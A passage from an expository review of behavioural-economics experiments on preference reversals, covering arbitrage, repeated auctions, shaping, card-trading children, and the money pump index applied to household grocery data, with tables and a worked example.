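Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the lesson much more obvious to subjects. Their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred, and named a "fair" price for each. They knew they would have to make any trade that agreed with these answers. If the answers were consistent, the subject moved on to the next pair. Otherwise, the experimenters carried out one round of arbitrage for real money and presented the same pair again, repeating this until the subject's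 prices agreed with their choice.

On the first pair of bets, 29 subjects reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The minimum was one losing round each, so together they went through about 20 extra rounds. Some subjects therefore repeated their inconsistent answers immediately after losing money on the same two bets, but they soon stopped.

Braga reports what each group did on the later pairs:

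| Pair | Earlier record | Subjects | Reversed on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 83 | 29 (35%) |
| Second | Reversed on the first pair | 29 | 5 (17%) |
| Second | Consistent on the first pair | 54 | 11 (20%) |
| Third | Reversed on the first pair | 29 | 0 |
| Third | Reversed on the second pair only | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Third | Consistent on both earlier pairs | 43 | 6 (14%) |

Twenty-nine people reversed on the first pair, 16 on the second and 7 on the third. Chu and Chu concluded that reversals diminish when arbitrage exploits them and that the learning lasts. The totals support this, but they don't show how many different people reversed. Of the 83 subjects, 46 reversed at least once and lost money, although they all knew that their answers were binding.

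The third pair offers the best comparison between people who had lost money and people who had not. Only one of the 40 who had lost money reversed on it, compared with six of the 43 who had not. A difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. But the people who had lost money had already shown that they were prone to reversals, so the comparison probably understates how much they learned. For the same reason, the similar reversal rates on the second pair (17 and 20%) don't mean that losing money had no effect.

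What the subjects learned is less clear, because nobody in this experiment played a bet. Subjects who answered consistently neither gained nor lost money, whichever bet they chose and whatever prices they named. A subject could pick a bet by tossing a coin, then price it at $4 and the other at $3, or price both the same, and lose nothing. Subjects therefore had a strong reason to make their answers match but no financial reason to consult their preferences. Braga concludes that the experiment provides no evidence that market environments reduce preference reversals.

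### Lessons that carried over

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether the consistency that people learn under arbitrage extends to questions where inconsistency loses them no money. It carried over, even when the new lotteries were hypothetical and offered environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, instead of money. People became consistent by lowering the values they stated, mainly for the $ bets.

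Subjects may give up inconsistent choices without losing money. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, taught some of their subjects about the money pump through hypothetical examples and took no money from them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that these examples had the same kinds of effect as real arbitrage. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's own students also gave up their reversals after a conversation that cost them nothing. An explanation did not persuade the student in the 1968 interview, but he was also free to keep his answers, whereas the subjects Chu and Chu caught could not move on until they changed theirs.

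But subjects who carry a lesson over to new questions have not necessarily discovered a preference, because a simple rule, such as "put the higher price on the bet you chose", is as easy to apply to questions about grizzly bears as to questions about dollars.

### A preference or a rule?

Someone who chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher can become consistent by changing the choice, raising the price of the P bet or lowering the price of the $ bet. Cherry and colleagues' subjects mostly lowered the price of the $ bet. If reversals come mostly from overpricing that bet, as Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found, lowering its price corrects the actual mistake. But it is also the easiest change for someone who only wants to stop losing money. The price of a P bet has little room to rise, since it is usually close to the most the bet can pay. The student in the interview had already priced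 the P bet at that maximum.

Cherry and Shogren found that after real or hypothetical arbitrage, people also tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the preference reversal task. This is harder to explain if people had learned only to match their prices to their choices, because a lottery valued on its own involves no choice that its price could contradict.

Perhaps these people had realised that they overvalue long shots. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants priced the $ bet far above the value their choices implied, so lower valuations would at least move in the right direction. But people who have just seen high prices lead to losses may also become wary of naming high prices, and would then lower their valuations whether or not those valuations had been too high.

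Loomes and Pogrebna's method could separate these explanations. After a round of arbitrage, an experimenter could ask people to choose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money, then compare their new price for the bet with the sum at which they switch from the bet to the money. If people had learned what the bet was worth to them, the two amounts would be the same. If they had only become cautious or learned to match their answers, the new price could be well above or below that sum and still protect them from the pump.

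Without such a test, it is safer to interpret most of these results as people learning a rule for avoiding losses. That explains everything in Chu and Chu's experiment, including how quickly people stopped paying, because finding two prices that match a choice takes far less thought than working out what a gamble is worth. The lower valuations of single lotteries suggest that some people learned more than this rule, but not that their new valuations were accurate.

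Loomes and colleagues point out that money pumps this transparent are rare outside the laboratory except in confidence tricks, where a person can lose money within minutes of giving the wrong answer. They suspect that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, protect people from these tricks more than consistent preferences do.

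## Whether ordinary markets make people consistent

Because open money pumps are rare in everyday life, Loomes and colleagues doubt that the results of the arbitrage experiments carry over to ordinary markets. Professional arbitrage strongly influences market prices, but it affects consumers only indirectly. A currency dealer who quotes inconsistent rates will quickly lose money to other dealers, but a shopper who overvalues one product relative to another may never find out, because no seller can see what she would have been willing to pay.

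Markets might still limit inconsistency in three other ways. People could learn from ordinary trading losses to correct their mistakes, which is the market discipline hypothesis. Losses could also drive inconsistent people out of the market. Or inconsistent people could stay and learn nothing, but have no effect on prices because other traders set them. Only the first would make anyone more consistent, and most of the experiments test it.

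### Five rounds of auctions

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price P bets and $ bets in repeated auctions. In the main version, five people each owned the same bet and stated a selling price. The experimenter bought the bet from whoever asked the least but paid the second-lowest price, so, as with random offers, sellers had no reason to exaggerate. The other four played their bets. Each bet went through five auctions in a row, and participants saw the results as they went along. They then chose between the two bets.

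Other participants either took part in an auction where the price fell steadily until only one person was still willing to sell, or priced the bets individually against random offers. Braga reports standard reversals as a percentage of choices of the P bet, and opposite reversals as a percentage of choices of the $ bet.

| Pricing method | Standard, first price | Opposite, first price | Standard, fifth price | Opposite, fifth price |
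|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, real money | 75.0% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Falling-price auction, real money | 62.1% | 72.7% | 31.0% | 63.6% |
| Falling-price auction, fixed pay | 92.9% | 16.7% | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| Random offers, real money | 72.7% | 11.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |

The first row has attracted the most attention. Across its 60 choices, 36 of the P bet and 24 of the $ bet, standard reversals fell from 27 to 10 while opposite reversals rose from 2 to 8. Total reversals fell by more than a third, and the usual asymmetry disappeared. Charles Plott, who had helped convince economists in 1979 that preference reversals were real, concluded in 1996 that they result from inexperience and weak motivation and go away with market experience. In his view, people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them.

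Repetition alone did not have this effect. Participants who priced bets against random offers also priced them five times. At the end, 4 of their 10 choices of the P bet still conflicted with their prices, compared with none of their 10 choices of the $ bet. These numbers are small, but they suggest that something about the auctions mattered.

### Learning from prices or copying them

People may have been responding to the market price itself. Cox and Grether found that people's prices tended to follow the last market price. Loomes and colleagues call this effect "shaping", in which people who are unsure what a bet is worth to them move their own price towards the market price, even though it contains no information about that worth.

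In a second-price selling auction, shaping reduces standard reversals whether or not anyone learns anything. Suppose five people ask for $4, $5, $7, $9 and $11 for the $ bet, and $3.00, $3.20, $3.40, $3.60 and $3.80 for the P bet. The market prices are the second-lowest asks, $5 and $3.20. If everyone then moves their ask halfway towards the market price, the median ask falls from $7 to $6 for the $ bet but only from $3.40 to $3.30 for the P bet. It falls more for the $ bet because people disagree more about its value and the market price is always near the bottom of the range.

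Another explanation, from Braga, is that participants learned something about the bets by gambling rather than from the market. Four out of five participants played their bet in every auction, and the $ bet usually lost. The possible loss did not affect people's first prices but did affect their later ones, which suggests that losing drew their attention to it. People who faced random offers would have played less often, since they would have had to price a bet at about $8 to play it four times out of five.

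To separate these explanations from a general effect of markets, Braga compared the second-price auction with one that sets the price at the second-highest figure instead of the second-lowest. If markets generally promote rational decisions, reversals should decline in both. If people are copying prices, reversals should persist or even increase when the price is the second-highest figure. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) titled their paper *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*. Cox and Grether's auction fits that description, since standard reversals declined while opposite ones became four times as common.

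### Auctions with a median price

Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to test market discipline without the bias from shaping. They first worked out when the hypothesis predicts that people will change their bids. Suppose a woman bids £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to her. If the market price is £4, she pays £1 more than the bet is worth to her and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, she gets a bargain, and if it is £6, she buys nothing. Her mistake costs her nothing in either case, so she has no reason to correct it.

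Under market discipline, people should therefore correct mistakes that lead to bad trades, until the market price reflects the true valuation of the person who sets it. Inconsistencies should eventually vanish from prices, though they may only become less common among individuals.

In their auctions, the market price was the median of the prices people stated, whether they were buying or selling. Shaping then pulls high prices down and low prices up, without the downward bias of a second-price selling auction. It also cannot move the market price, because the person who stated the median is already at that price and everyone else moves towards it.

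The participants were 175 students at the University of East Anglia, in 33 groups of five or seven. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4, with expected values of £3.42 and £3.24. Each group went through six rounds of buying and six rounds of selling for each bet. Participants said yes or no to trading at particular prices, which is easier to understand than being asked for a maximum or minimum price. At the end they chose between the two bets.

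| | Standard, round 1 | Opposite, round 1 | Standard, round 6 | Opposite, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 10 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 10 | 41 | 12 |

With selling prices, the asymmetry between standard and opposite reversals shrank, but the total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61. With buying prices, almost nothing changed. In the last round of selling, 58 people set prices close to the market price for both bets. Of these, 17 made standard reversals and 5 made opposite ones, much like everyone else, though they should have been the most consistent because they had the most influence on the market price.

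The same auctions did reduce a different inconsistency. In the first round, the students asked for £1.46 more to sell the $ bet than they would pay to buy it, but by the sixth round this gap was £0.53. For the P bet, it fell from £0.60 to £0.40. The last-round gaps in market prices were small enough to be due to chance. So the students could change their prices in response to the auctions, which makes the survival of preference reversals harder to blame on too little practice.

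Loomes and colleagues suggest that people ask too much and bid too little partly because they mistake the auction for bargaining. Missing a good trade can correct that mistake. But a student who overprices the $ bet because he starts from the £18 prize gets no such correction, because if he values the bet at £5 and buys it for £4, he will think he has done well.

A bidder might think differently after losing a few bets, but Loomes and colleagues did not play out any bets during the auctions. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that prices alone do not remove preference reversals, but weaker evidence about markets where people quickly find out what they have bought. It differs from Cox and Grether's experiment in both the pricing rule and whether people could play the bets, so comparing the results does not show whether shaping or playing the bets caused the earlier decline in reversals.

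There is little evidence about whole groups. In some groups, most members chose the P bet but the group put a higher price on the $ bet. The number of such groups fell from 10 to 3 in selling auctions and rose from 5 to 8 in buying auctions. Loomes and colleagues considered these numbers too small for useful statistical tests, so the experiment leaves open whether prices can be free of reversals when the people who set them still show reversals.

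### Cars and delayed payments

In 1994 the economist Peter Bohm looked for reversals among people who wanted to buy the goods on offer. He offered two old cars, a Volvo and an Opel, to 26 Swedish students who had registered as potential buyers. They said which car they preferred and bid for both in a second-price auction. Bohm regarded the reliable but dull Volvo as a P bet, and the Opel, with red plush upholstery and a good radio, as a $ bet. None of the students bid more for the car they had rejected. Twenty-two bid more for the car they preferred, and the other four bid the same amount for both without saying they were indifferent.

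Braga objects that the cars were not a real P and $ pair. If people overprice $ bets because of scale compatibility, there was little reason to expect the students to overprice the Opel, because the pleasure of driving it isn't a sum of money. They also had five days to think about a single pair, and could easily have noticed that their bids should match their choice. I find the objection convincing. The study mostly shows that reversals are not universal.

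Bohm's other 1994 study is better evidence because it used delayed payments, which were already known to produce reversals. Finance students and bank staff compared 1,000 kronor in three months with 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62 and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one, and fewer than 15% of those who chose the later payment did the opposite. Among 32 students who bid real money, the figures were 15% and 18%. Neither financial training nor trading losses can explain the difference, since both groups had the training and each student bid only once. Real stakes may have been enough by themselves to reduce reversals, at least for people used to thinking about interest.

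### Children who trade sports cards

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested whether experience in one market makes people more consistent elsewhere. At a shopping mall in the southern United States, they gave each of 277 children and teenagers eleven sheets of paper, each offering a different set of combinations of juice and chips. The participants chose one combination from each sheet and received one of their choices.

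A child who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B. If the same child elsewhere chooses B when they could have had more than A, their choices form a cycle. This violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which also rules out longer cycles.

Some of the children were card traders who had come to the mall for a sports card show. Of these, 66% made choices with no violations, compared with 34% of the others. Trading may have taught them consistency, but the same difference would appear if inconsistent children tended to give up trading or never started. To find out, List and Millimet gave about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to some of the non-traders, chosen by the hour of their visit. Seven months later, they tested 104 of the original participants again, using gum and candy bars.

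Children who had received cards and traded them now averaged 2.85 violations, while children who had received none and stayed out of the market averaged 3.78. A difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.32). The comparison also isn't fully random, because it leaves out two children who never traded their cards and eight who entered the market without a gift. After adjusting for such problems, List and Millimet conclude that trading makes people more consistent and that new traders made nearly four fewer violations. They may be right, but the simple comparison supports their conclusion only weakly.

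To test whether inconsistent people distort prices, they also set up bargaining markets in which all the buyers were children who had made inconsistent choices. After a few rounds, prices and the number of trades came close to what standard theory predicts. But the sellers took most of the gains from trade, whereas experienced and consistent buyers got a more equal share. A market can work efficiently while its inconsistent buyers do badly, so efficient prices are not evidence that the buyers have learned anything.

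### Money pumps in supermarket data

In 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index, which measures how much an arbitrageur could have made from a shopper's inconsistent purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example that works for any three products, such as bread, milk and apples. A woman buys one loaf, one carton of milk and two bags of apples on her first trip, and one loaf, two cartons and one bag on her second.

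| | Bread | Milk | Apples | Cost of first basket | Cost of second basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $2 | $1 | $4 | $11 (bought) | $8 |
| Second trip | $2 | $3 | $1 | $7 | $9 (bought) |

On each trip she could have bought the other basket for less, so her purchases form a cycle. She bought more milk when milk was expensive, and more apples when apples were expensive. An arbitrageur who could buy each basket at the lower price and sell it to her for what she actually paid would make $3 on one trip's prices and $2 on the other's. Writing p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p, the index is

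[(p₁·x₁ − p₁·x₂) + (p₂·x₂ − p₂·x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 0.25.

The arbitrageur could take a quarter of what she spent. For a longer cycle, this share is the sum of the differences between the cost of each basket and the cost of the next one at the same prices, divided by the total spent on all the baskets in the cycle.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to the grocery purchases of 494 American households and found at least one cycle in 396 of them. For those 396, the index averaged about 6% of the spending within a cycle, not of the household's whole grocery bill.

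The original figure came from cycles of at most four purchases, because there are so many longer ones. A set of 25 purchases can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader avoids counting them all by repeatedly putting a household's purchases in random order and taking from each ordering a small set of cycles from which all the others can be built. After a correction for how often each length of cycle turns up, the average converges on the true average. The new estimate is 6.07%, compared with 6.10% originally, so leaving out longer cycles had made almost no difference.

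The index is calculated from purchase records, and nobody actually took this money from the shoppers. To do so, an arbitrageur would have needed to trade at the prices of two different trips and to know in advance what the household would buy. Unlike Chu and Chu's subjects, the shoppers therefore had no such losses to learn from. The cycles also don't prove that anyone's preferences were inconsistent at any one time, since a household that wanted apples one month and milk the next would produce the same record.

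Most of these violations also provide little evidence about transitivity, because they involve only two options: a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for A over B and then for B over A. Of the 396 households with cycles, 395 had at least one of this kind.

A household with no violations has not necessarily chosen consistently. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible behaviour that passes the test approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of products grows. In their example with two shopping trips, 82% of possible purchases pass with two products and about 95% with three. A cycle requires a basket tilted towards products that were relatively expensive when the shopper bought them, and someone who spreads their spending at random over hundreds of products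 will rarely have one.

More observations make violations easier to find. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) analysed daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households over an average of 129 shopping days each, treating each barcode as a separate product. Their efficiency index equals 1 when there are no violations and falls as violations become more costly. It averaged 0.51, compared with 0.97 in the data of Echenique, Lee and Shum, who had combined purchases into 26 periods and broad product categories.

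Crawford and Pless interpret their figure as a waste of about half the household's budget, which seems much too strong. The index depends on a household's worst violation, so one inconsistent pair of shopping days can determine the score for the year. And about 98% of the prices they needed were missing, because a household's records contain a price only for products it bought that day. They filled the gaps with random draws from prices recorded at other times.

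Their comparisons between households are more informative about learning. Compared with respondents aged 35 to 49, those aged 65 or over scored about 7 percentage points lower and those under 35 scored about 7 points higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if years of shopping made people consistent. Age groups differ in many other ways, including how often they shop, so the result doesn't show that experience makes people less consistent. But it doesn't support the market discipline hypothesis either, even though this is the market where people have had the most practice.
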